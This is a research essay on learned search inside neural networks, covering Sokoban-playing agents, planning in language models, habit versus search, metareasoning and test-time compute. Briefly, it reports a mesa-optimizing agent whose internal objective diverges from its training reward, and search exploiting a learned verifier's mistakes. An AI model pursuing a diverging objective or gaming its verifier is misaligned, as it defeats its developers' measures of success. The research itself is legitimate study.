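The best evidence for learned search comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied DRC, a recurrent agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019. It learns from rewards alone, without a world model or built-in planner. Its three layers run three times before each move, and its internal state carries over to the next.

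In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent's first route was obvious but blocked, and the agent replaced it with a longer one.

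To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited the agent's activations to represent the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by that route, and how often it did so after edits of similar size in random directions.

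| Edited layer | Agent takes the long way | With random edits | Box takes the long way | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at around the time its plans became readable. Extra time should not improve answers that come from a fixed store.

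In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another DRC agent, which made it clearer how the agent compares routes. They found 59 channels, or grids of activations, that hold its plans. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

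The algorithm has four parts:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Learned weights extend each route a square at a time, going straight where possible and turning where not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route and erase it, which lets an alternative take over.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other.

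When the researchers removed the weights responsible for the last step, both routes stayed active. The agent therefore generates alternatives, checks whether they are possible and selects one, which is search by any ordinary standard. The same structures appeared in four other networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained separately.

This search needs very little computation. On a 10 × 10 board, the network updates all 400 combinations of a square and a direction together, which it can do because each push affects only neighbouring squares. It never lists the 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of thirty moves in four directions. Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban, so a search that fits the structure of the puzzle can compete with a general planner that programmers built in.

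The learned method also works on larger boards than those used in training. An agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and add that the agent's internal objective differs slightly from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the plan activations don't measure length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box with a target, and the researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one.

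Whether the agent meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads it. The same activations represent both the plan and how good it is, so the agent, unlike a conventional planner, has no separate objective that someone could replace. The agent is also small and does one task. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Ms. Pacman, but they leave open whether a general agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

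### Gradient descent inside a Transformer

Some researchers have argued that Transformers contain a different kind of optimizer, which runs gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Suppose the prompt gives pairs of numbers (x, y), and the model has to predict y for a new x. A simple method is to fit y = wx by starting at w = 0 and taking a gradient step to reduce the squared error. With a step size η, the prediction for a new input x′ is

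η × Σ yᵢ xᵢ x′,

where the sum runs over the examples. An attention layer without its usual normalization computes a sum of the same form. It compares the new input with each xᵢ and adds up the yᵢ, weighted by the results.

For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit y = 2x. With a step size of 0.1 and x′ = 3, the layer returns 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3, which is what one gradient step gives. The right answer is 6. A second layer can take another step and reach 4.5, and a third reaches 5.25. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that small Transformers trained on such problems learn weights that behave this way.

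Researchers dispute how far the result extends. Deqing Fu and colleagues found in the same year that the error of Transformers trained on linear regression falls much faster from layer to layer than gradient descent allows, and that this pattern looks more like Newton's method, which also uses curvature. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi questioned whether the account applies to real language models at all. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but changing the order of the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer.

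Even in the small networks, the optimizer fits a prediction rule to data and doesn't choose actions by their consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this may count as mesa-optimization of the regression error, but not as agentic behaviour.

### Planning a rhyme

The evidence from language models is more ambiguous. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its activations represented both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model usually ended with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, they inserted a word of their own into the activations at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they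 found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

The model had two candidates available and prepared the line for one of them. The experiments don't show that it worked out the line for each candidate before choosing, so it planned, but there is no clear evidence that it searched.

Later studies reach different conclusions about how common such plans are. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added it at a single point at the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, this changed the second line's rhyme about as reliably as the models normally rhyme. They call implicit planning universal. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) also reports replicating Anthropic's finding in open models.

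But an edit like this can change the rhyme even if the model has no plan. Editing the last word of the first line may only change the sound the model refers back to when it produces the rhyme. To separate the two possibilities, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both the last word and the line break after it. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the larger models of all three families tested. Yet replacing the activations there changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions. The same edit had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the rhyming word itself.

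In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) counted something as a plan only if it shaped the words before the target word as well as the target itself. Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already represent "accountant" to continue with "an". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internal features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an" when it was correct. When they suppressed that model's features for the coming noun, it produced "an" less often in these cases.

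In couplets, the same models did little planning of this kind. Steering the two largest toward a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme didn't make it more likely. The models mostly started the second line without having selected an ending, then used the earlier text to find a rhyme as the line neared its end. Maar and colleagues, by contrast, found that lines written to rhyme tended to lead to the right sound even with the first line removed. The tests differ, since Maar and colleagues compared ordinary lines with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen compared steered lines with the originals.

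Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. The model predicts each token of an existing text, so if it wrongly expects "a" before "accountant", its next prediction is still based on the correct "an". In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, and a poor start can lower the reward for the whole answer. This may put more pressure on it to plan.

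## Is an agent governed throughout by consequentialist search too expensive?

The searches that researchers have found inside trained networks are narrow, and learned habits surround them. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, published in 2023, argues that capable systems have to work this way. It contrasts them with total optimizers, which choose every action by predicting its consequences for the same fixed final goals. The argument has four steps:

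1. For each decision, a system in use has far less compute and time than its training had.
2. Predicting the long-run consequences of an action takes a lot of computation and is sometimes impossible, whereas training observes what actually happened.
3. Training can therefore select habits that lead to good results, and following a habit takes little computation.
4. Capable systems will therefore act mostly on habits and search only on particular tasks.

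The essay calls its conclusions tentative, although it adds that "it can't really be any other way".

### Compute and time in use

Companies train models for months in large data centres, but the finished model has to be cheap enough to run at a profit, sometimes on a phone. The essay also compares the trillions of tokens that language models learned from with the few thousand they could read at once in 2023. Some can now read a million at once, but the training data is still at least a million times larger.

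This scarcity applies to each decision, not to use as a whole. Suppose training takes 10²⁵ operations and each answer takes 10¹⁵. At a billion answers a day, ten days of use takes as much compute as training did. A developer with that much compute can't give every answer a thousand times the usual amount, but can easily do so for a few.

Deadlines work similarly. According to an essay published by Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. A robot that has to correct its balance within a hundredth of a second has no time to plan the correction and must rely on habit, but it can plan tomorrow's route at the same time.

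### Predicting results and observing them

According to the essay, chaos limits how far ahead a planner can predict, however much compute it has. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days.

Chaos also makes training harder, because an observed result depends on everything else that happened as well as the action. If one habit succeeds 51% of the time and another 50%, training needs about 20,000 trials of each before the difference is twice the typical random error.

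Training also can't make use of results that arrive after it ends. Evolution has had almost unlimited time for results to affect selection, but according to the essay, current machine learning generally uses periods of fixed length. The results of choosing where to build a factory emerge over decades, and no developer can wait for thousands of such choices to succeed or fail. An agent making that choice must either predict the results or rely on habits from shorter tasks.

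Prediction can also take much less computation than the essay suggests if the agent has learned a value function. According to one of the essay's footnotes, an agent that always takes the action with the highest learned value is best described as optimizing that value function. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess network does this by scoring every legal move and picking the best. With 30 legal moves, that takes 30 passes through the network, though some networks score every action in one pass. On this reading, an agent can optimize at every step with little more computation than a habit needs, because most of the predicting happened during training. The essay's argument about computation therefore works only against agents that predict consequences afresh for every action.

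### How well habits do

Habits do nearly as well as search in some tasks but not in others. They nearly matched search for MuZero in many Atari games, but fell far short of it for AlphaGo Zero in Go.

Habits also depend on the world staying as it was during training. The essay concedes that its conclusion is less true of humans, who no longer live in the environment evolution adapted them to. It suggests that selection among cultures acts as another outer process, but presents the human case as unlikely to generalize.

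Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much the outer process contributes. One estimated that human evolution supplies at most about 75 bits of selection per generation. The commenter put each line of code at more than 75 bits, and a programmer can write 1,000 lines in a day, so one day's work would exceed a generation of evolution a thousandfold. Another replied that evolution tests a complex organism in a complex environment, which is a much better test than a programmer can apply. That supports trusting inherited habits on old problems, such as avoiding injury. But evolution never tested anyone on programming, so a programmer has to work out most of the answer during their lifetime.

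### Does physics forbid total optimization?

The essay's claim that physics rules out total optimization in the real world is plausible if the agent must find the best possible action. Even in chess, examining every line of play to the end would take longer than the universe has existed.

An agent doesn't need the best possible action, though. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities and is NP-hard. Solvers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. The last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation, but few users need it.

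*10 quick takes about AGI* explains why claims that ideal utility maximization is intractable are somewhat misleading. NP-hardness limits algorithms that must solve every case exactly, but an agent faces particular cases and can exploit their regularities, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem.

Real-world goals are harder to approximate than round trips. The solver knows the distance between every two cities, and mathematicians can calculate a lower bound on the tour's length, which is how they know the error is at most 0.0474%. Nobody can calculate the most lives an agent could save, so nobody could tell how close its plan came to the best one. The plan might be far from the best and still be better than any rival's.

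The claim about physics therefore doesn't rule out approximate total optimization. Whether such an agent could compete depends on how much computation it would need.

### Searching only when it matters

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and searching takes 1,000 times as much computation as following a habit. The table shows the total computation for the day, where one unit is the computation needed for one habitual decision.

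| Decisions made by search | Units per day | Compared with habits alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 19,990 | 2 |
| 100 | 109,900 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,009,000 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

Searching on every decision multiplies the computation by 1,000, but searching on ten of them only doubles it. Those ten can determine most of what the agent does. For example, someone who thinks hard about which job to take also decides where they will commute for years, and they then make the trip each morning out of habit.

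This agent is not a total optimizer by the essay's definition, because search doesn't choose its individual actions. But the same final goals can still govern its whole life if they determine which habits it follows and when it drops them. The argument about computation therefore rules out very little of what people fear or hope for from such an agent.

The total computation depends on how much each search takes and how often the agent searches. If a search took a million times as much computation as a habit, ten searches a day would multiply the total by about 1,000. Even a doubling has to be worthwhile, because a rival could use the same computation to run a larger network with better habits.

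Search can also improve an agent's habits. One commenter on the essay accepted that explicit thought is slow and that powerful AI systems would use learned rules for most decisions, but thought these systems would still need explicit thought to handle new situations and update the rules. If a search that takes 1,000 units of computation finds a better habit, and the agent uses that habit 1,000 times, the search adds only one unit per use.

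### Pursuing a goal without searching

The essay distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic optimization. A system optimizes behaviourally if it reliably brings about unlikely results that score well on a simple objective, and mechanistically if it finds those results by internal search. The argument about computation applies only to mechanistic optimization, and a system can optimize behaviourally without such search. A young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter without having to predict that food will run out. Evolution selected a habit that helps it survive, so it behaves much as a planner with the goal of survival would.

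The difference shows in unfamiliar surroundings. A squirrel that grows up indoors may make the same digging movements on a bare floor, whereas a planner with an accurate model would stop because the movements achieve nothing there.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a companion essay, argues that intelligent systems act on many learned values that depend on context, and that maximizing one fixed function may be unnatural for them. A commenter replied that such agents can still be goal-directed, and that over time they may remove conflicts among their values without becoming maximizers. The essay's author doubted that the term "goal-directed" should cover both these agents and maximizers, because the two would behave very differently in extreme cases.

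Another commenter pointed out that an agent with changeable values could build a maximizer without becoming one. The author answered that people don't know how to design sophisticated intelligent systems directly and can only find them through training, which doesn't produce maximizers. The commenter replied that someone could still build one on purpose, since "you can always wrap a mind in a plan evaluation loop". The mind proposes plans, and the loop predicts where each one leads and carries out the best. The commenter called this somewhat inefficient but expected it to become more efficient with enough effort.

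The loop is simple to program, and training can supply its parts, as it does in AlphaZero. The author's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that maximizers will emerge by themselves, but not to doubt that people could build them.

### What a computation is worth

An agent that searches on ten decisions out of 10,000 has to pick the right ten. This is the problem of metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about and whether further thinking is worth the resources it uses. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the basic theory around 1991. They treated each computation as an action that uses resources and may improve a later choice.

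Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, sets out the mathematics. Write m(a) for the value that the agent currently expects from action a. If the agent will act immediately after a computation c, the net value of that computation is

E[highest m(a) after c] − highest m(a) now − cost of c.

For example, suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. Without further thought the agent takes A, since B is worth 9 on average. If the agent first computes B's value, it takes B half the time and gets 14, and otherwise takes A and gets 10. This raises its average from 10 to 12, so the computation is worthwhile if it uses resources worth less than 2.

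If B could be worth only 4 or 9, the same computation would have no value, because the agent would take A either way. Tuisov proves that an agent that picks the most informative computation can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the best computation's value.

The formula can make the agent stop too early because it counts only the benefit of the next computation. Suppose A is worth 10, and B is worth 7 plus two unknown amounts, each equally likely to be +2.5 or −2.5. Working out one of them raises B to 9.5 at most, which is still below A, so the formula gives the computation no value. But in one case out of four both amounts are positive and B is worth 12. An agent that works out the second amount only when the first is positive gains 0.5 on average. If each computation reduces that gain by 0.1, the average reduction is 0.15, which leaves a net gain of 0.35.

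A maximizer also settles for less than the best option when the computation it uses counts against its utility. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a machine that sells tickets with random values between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. If the best so far is worth x, another ticket adds (1 − x)²/2 on average, so the player should stop once this falls below the ticket price.

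At a price of 0.02, the player should accept any ticket worth at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. At a hundredth of that price, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the average to 50 tickets. An agent that counts computation among the consequences of its choices will therefore often stop at a good-enough plan, or follow a habit without looking for a plan at all. According to the essay, this depends on counting all of the computation. If computation on another machine isn't counted, passing its thinking to that machine may be one of the agent's best options.

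### Deciding how to decide

Metareasoning uses computation too. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the agent has to check each one to find the ten that deserve a search. If a check takes a tenth of a unit, the checks add only 1,000 units to the day's 19,990. If it takes ten units, they add 100,000, and the agent uses about 12 times as much computation as it would with habits alone. The agent could think about which decisions to check, but this thinking would also need justifying, and so on without end.

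Perfect metareasoning doesn't solve the problem because, as Tuisov notes, finding the best sequence of computations is generally as hard as the search it is supposed to guide. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) also calls the exact problem intractable, but adds that some metareasoning can work better than none or the full amount. For instance, planners that use the one-step formula have outperformed planners that don't assess their own computations. The formula stops the regress because the agent applies it without checking whether applying it is worthwhile.

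Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard of rationality that avoids the regress. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, however long it takes to find. The statistician I. J. Good's "Type II" rationality deducts the cost of thinking, but it requires perfect management of that thinking, which the website CogSci Summaries calls unrealistic. Bounded optimality applies to the agent's program as a whole. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

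l* = argmax over programs l that can run on M of V(l, M, E),

where V is the average result of running the program. The program doesn't have to justify its own thinking. If a list of habits gives the best results on that machine, the list is bounded-optimal, and adding a planner would make the agent less rational by this standard.

Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well on hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. This makes proofs easier, but the factor could be 1,000, so a program that qualifies may still be far too slow to compete.

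The agent's designer has to find the program. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be impossible, because the design problem is itself intractable. It is also unclear which problems the designer should expect the agent to face. But the designer can look for a good program instead of a provably best one, and has to do so only once. This search is nested, with an outer process that adjusts the rule for when to think and an inner process that runs the agent to test the rule.

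*Learning to Select Computations* (2018) does this with a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search. The value of the information from a computation lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is calculated as if the agent acts immediately afterwards, and the upper one as if it goes on to learn everything relevant. In the example with two unknown amounts, these are 0 and 0.5. The method learns from experience how to combine such quantities into an estimate, so it doesn't have to work out every possible sequence of thoughts.

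### Learning when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained agents to choose between habits and planning in five kinds of task. Each agent had four networks trained to imitate a planner on half of the task layouts. The agent could follow the networks' combined suggestion or call the planner for a short, medium or long sequence of actions. Each action took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit for every step of the plan.

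A further network made the choice. Its inputs were the four networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal, the agent's previous choice, and a short history of these values. Computing them required no planning, so each choice took little computation. Reinforcement learning trained the network to minimise the total time the agent took to reach the goal. The table compares this agent with agents that always planned, using whichever plan length worked best for the task, and with agents that never planned.

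| Task | Learned choice | Always plan | Never plan | Choices left to habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 | 44% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 | 24% |
| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 | 77% |
| Solving a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 | 51% |
| Steering around objects | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 | 20% |

The learned choice was fastest in every task, but its advantage over constant planning ranged from 4% in steering to 59% with the robot arm. The last column counts choices, and one choice to plan covers many steps, so habits controlled a smaller share of the movement than its percentages suggest.

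Removing the uncertainty reading raised the average time from 24.1 to 36.8 units, and removing the history raised it to 43.5. The agents planned less when planning took more time. When a little randomness disturbed their actions, the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%, because a long plan goes further wrong before the agent can correct it.

In another experiment, Labiosa and Hanna kept training the habits on the planner's latest actions. In all three tasks they tried, the agent planned less and less until it acted entirely on habit. This supports the essay's view that an agent in a fixed environment eventually no longer needs search. An agent that keeps meeting new situations would never reach that point.

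The planner in these experiments had an exact model of the world, and nothing else moved while it planned, so the results probably overstate how well planning works. The researchers also chose how much to penalise planning and didn't count the computation used in training. The results show that an agent can learn when to plan, but not that this is the best use of a given amount of total compute.

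### Learning when to stop

An agent can also decide during a search whether to continue. In the planner Thinker, a network chooses each step through the tree of options, and the planner takes a fixed number of steps before every move. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) added an action that ends the search and gave the agent a small penalty for each step during training.

The agents packed a knapsack by choosing from nine items of different weights and values. A perfect packing scored 1 before penalties. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the modified agent averaged 3.4 steps per move and scored 0.954. The best version with a fixed number of steps per move used nine and scored 0.932.

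The agent also learned when to search. In one run of the ordinary version, it didn't search before the first choice and searched more as the knapsack filled. When Wang added a large bonus for a perfect packing, the agent often used the maximum of 20 steps before the first choice, because one wrong item could make it lose the bonus.

Learning to stop didn't always work. With a smaller bonus and a penalty of 0.008, the modified agent searched too little and scored 1.212, against 1.600 for the best fixed number of steps. With the large bonus and no penalty, it used nearly 20 steps per move and still scored slightly below the fixed version. Wang also leaves out the compute used in training, so a designer with only a few knapsacks to pack might do better trying several fixed numbers of steps and keeping the best.

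### Language models that predict their own success

A language model can use similar reasoning to decide how many answers to attempt. Suppose a checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of success by p(1 − p). That is 24 percentage points for a problem the model solves 40% of the time, but less than 5 points at 95% and about 1 point at 1%. A fixed number of attempts therefore wastes computation on problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

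Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, trained models to predict both how good an answer will turn out to be and how many more tokens it will take. The model makes these predictions at every token, using entries in its output that normally go unused, so they require no extra passes. A small program then decides which partial answers to continue and whether to start new ones. It looks for the set of answers with the highest

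expected quality of the best answer − β × [α × expected total tokens + (1 − α) × expected length of the longest].

β is the penalty for computation, and α sets how much total computation counts relative to waiting time. Comparing every possible set would take too long, so the program considers only a few promising ones, applies the same cutoff length to all of them, and reconsiders only at fixed intervals. These simplifications keep the metareasoning from taking much computation.

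Manvi and colleagues compared the method with a majority vote over a fixed number of answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the method raised a 1.2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.6% to 60.9%. It also lowered a weighted average of waiting time (90%) and computation (10%) from 1.60 to 1.35 times that of a single answer. On a mixed set that included many easier problems, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.0%. The method also did better than majority voting when only computation was counted.

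The method needed both predictions. Another model's accuracy on the AIME problems was 65.8% with the full method, but 43.3% when the researchers dropped every answer whose predicted quality fell below a threshold, ignoring length and the value of further attempts. An answer with a modest chance of being right can be worth finishing if it needs only a few more tokens.

The method works only as well as the model can judge its own answers. Manvi and colleagues also tested a version in which they trained only the model's output layer. At the end of an answer, this version identified just 12% of the wrong ones, compared with 82% for the full version. It also overestimated how much the quality of its answers would vary, and therefore how much extra attempts would help, so it used far more computation than the improvement justified.

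## Search at inference time in reasoning models and agents

Manvi and colleagues' method sets how many answers a language model should attempt, but repeated attempts are only one way to use more inference-time compute. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe all such methods in terms of a proposer, which writes answers or pieces of answers, and a verifier, which chooses among them. Extra computation can improve either part.

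### Four ways to search with a language model

A reasoning model can search within a single chain of thought. It tries an approach and, if that fails, returns to an earlier step, often after writing "wait". Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a chain of 20,000 tokens from a model with 10¹¹ parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Writing out its steps also lets the model carry out far more sequential steps than its layers allow in one pass.

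Longer chains of reasoning eventually stop helping. In *Think Right*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to leave out redundant steps, especially on easy problems. Across four test sets, its average answer shrank from 7,600 tokens to 4,800, while its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 48.2%. Part of that gain may come from more answers finishing within the 10,000-token limit, since the original model's answers to AIME problems averaged 9,200 tokens.

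The model can also write N separate answers and have a vote or a verifier pick one. This takes N times as much computation as a single answer, but with enough chips it takes little more time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared voting with longer chains on mathematics problems. Longer chains needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach it 1.6 times as fast. The better method therefore depends on whether computation or time is scarcer.

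Tree search judges partial answers. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one in 1,024 complete attempts succeeds on average, so the model writes about 10,000 steps to get a correct solution. If a verifier can judge each step as it appears, the model rewrites only the wrong ones, averaging two tries per step and about 20 steps in total. But the saving depends on the verifier's accuracy. If it accepts a tenth of the wrong steps, each accepted step is right 91% of the time, and the whole solution only 39% of the time.

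An agent gets its feedback from outside the model. A coding agent, for example, edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Much of the computation goes into rereading the record of earlier steps. If each of 100 actions adds 1,000 tokens to this record, and the model reads all of it after every action, it reads about 5 million tokens in total. Providers store intermediate results for text the model has already read, which greatly reduces the computation needed to reread it. An agent can retry safely only if it can undo its actions or they do no harm when they fail.

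The best method depends on the difficulty of the question. Snell and colleagues found that revising the first answer worked better than starting again on easy questions, where that answer is often nearly right. Harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the mixture according to difficulty, they matched the accuracy of 256 independent answers with only 64, but that figure excludes the 2,048 answers they used to estimate each question's difficulty.

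### When nobody can check the answer

Another attempt can't make the result worse if a perfect checker picks the answer, but it can if voting picks it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 1,000 attempts almost always picks that wrong answer.

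An imperfect checker sets a different limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, the first answer to pass has a 69% chance of being right. On a harder problem that the model solves 1% of the time, that chance falls to 17%. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that the first one to pass is right.

Search can exploit the errors of a learned verifier. Snell and colleagues first trained a verifier on a public collection of GPT-4 solutions that people had labelled step by step. Even using it to pick the best of several answers from their own model, PaLM 2, exploited the verifier's mistakes. They then trained a new verifier on PaLM 2's solutions. To label a step, they had the model finish the solution several times from there and estimated how often it succeeded. Building the verifier was therefore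 a nested search too, since each label required several attempts run to completion.

Video generation shows how much computation search takes when quality is a matter of judgment. In *CachedSearch*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) used a model that takes 68 seconds to make a short clip and a learned scorer that rates eight still frames from it. Picking the best of two clips raised the score by 0.30, the best of four by 0.51 and the best of eight by 0.75, so each doubling of the computation added between 0.2 and 0.3. The same scorer chose the best clip and measured the gain, so viewers might see less improvement.

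Saini and colleagues saved time by making rough drafts that reuse intermediate results and take about half as long as full-quality versions. They scored eight drafts and remade only the winner at full quality. This kept 94.7% of the gain in 63% of the time needed to make all eight at full quality. The drafts were often ranked differently from the full-quality versions, but mostly where two candidates had nearly equal scores and the choice hardly mattered. If each of N drafts takes a fraction γ of the full time, the method saves time when N is greater than 1/(1 − γ), or more than two candidates here. Delivering the drafts themselves would have been faster, but the strongest shortcuts reduced the motion in the clips, and a scorer that uses still frames can miss that.

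### Trading training for inference

A designer can often reach the same performance with more training and less search, or the reverse. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method and tested them with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training made up for cutting search by a factor of about fifteen, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected inference to need much less compute than training, and suggested that it can replace training because a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all of them.

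The exchange rate determines the best split of the total, C_train + n × C_inference. In Jones's experiment, C_inference is proportional to 1/C_trainᵃ at a fixed playing strength, where a = log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

C_train = a × n × C_inference.

Training should therefore take about 1.2 times as much computation as all the uses together. If the number of uses, n, becomes 100 times as large, the best plan has about 8 times as much training and a twelfth as much search per use. A network that will play only a few games needs little training and a lot of search.

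Snell and colleagues worked out a similar comparison for language models. Suppose a model takes X operations to train and Y over all its uses. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same text, takes M(X + Y). The smaller model can match this total by using k times as much computation per answer, where

k = M + (M − 1) X/Y.

By the earlier rule of thumb, a token takes three times as much computation in training as in use, so X/Y is three times the ratio of training tokens to tokens written in use. With M = 14, the smaller model can use 258 times its normal computation per answer if it will write 0.16 tokens for each training token, but only 16 times if it will write 22.

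On competition mathematics, the smaller model with search did better on easy and intermediate questions, or when the model would be used little. The larger model did better on the hardest questions and under heavy use. Extra search helped very little on the hardest questions, even in large amounts.

The methods have improved since that comparison. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters, using search, outperformed one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 problem set. At two operations per parameter for each token, the small model can write 405 tokens with the compute the large one uses to write one. The paper also reports that the best search method depends heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem.

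The value of each answer matters as well as the number of answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford observes that reasoning models often go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark when they use 100 times as much inference compute. Each tenfold increase then adds about 30 percentage points. On this curve, the best amount to spend on an attempt is about 13% of what a right answer is worth. Suppose 20% accuracy costs $0.10 per question and 80% costs $10. If a right answer is worth $10, the user should spend $1.30 and will get a right answer 53% of the time. If it is worth $77 or more, spending the full $10 is justified. Past that point the curve usually flattens, so spending more may not produce a proof even if the proof is worth millions.

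### What reinforcement learning on reasoning costs

Training a reasoning model is a nested search. The outer search is gradient descent, and the inner one generates complete chains of thought, each of which may contain another search. For every problem in a training step, Singh and colleagues had the model write eight attempts, then raised the probability of those that did better than the rest. At 7,600 tokens per attempt, one pass through their training set of about 17,000 problems takes about a billion tokens.

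Those billion tokens yield 136,000 right-or-wrong results, which carry at most 136,000 bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that each token of ordinary text supplies about 3 bits during most of pretraining. A billion such tokens would supply about 3 billion bits, over 20,000 times as many. Ord guesses that each attempt at a task near the limit of what agents could do in 2025 took a million tokens or more, which would make the gap far wider.

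A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, an attempt provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08. A model therefore learns very little from problems that are far too hard, however many attempts it makes.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may not absorb everything in the text. Much of the text is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task. But he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial scores.

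Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart, using 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning across o1 and its successor o3 raised the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

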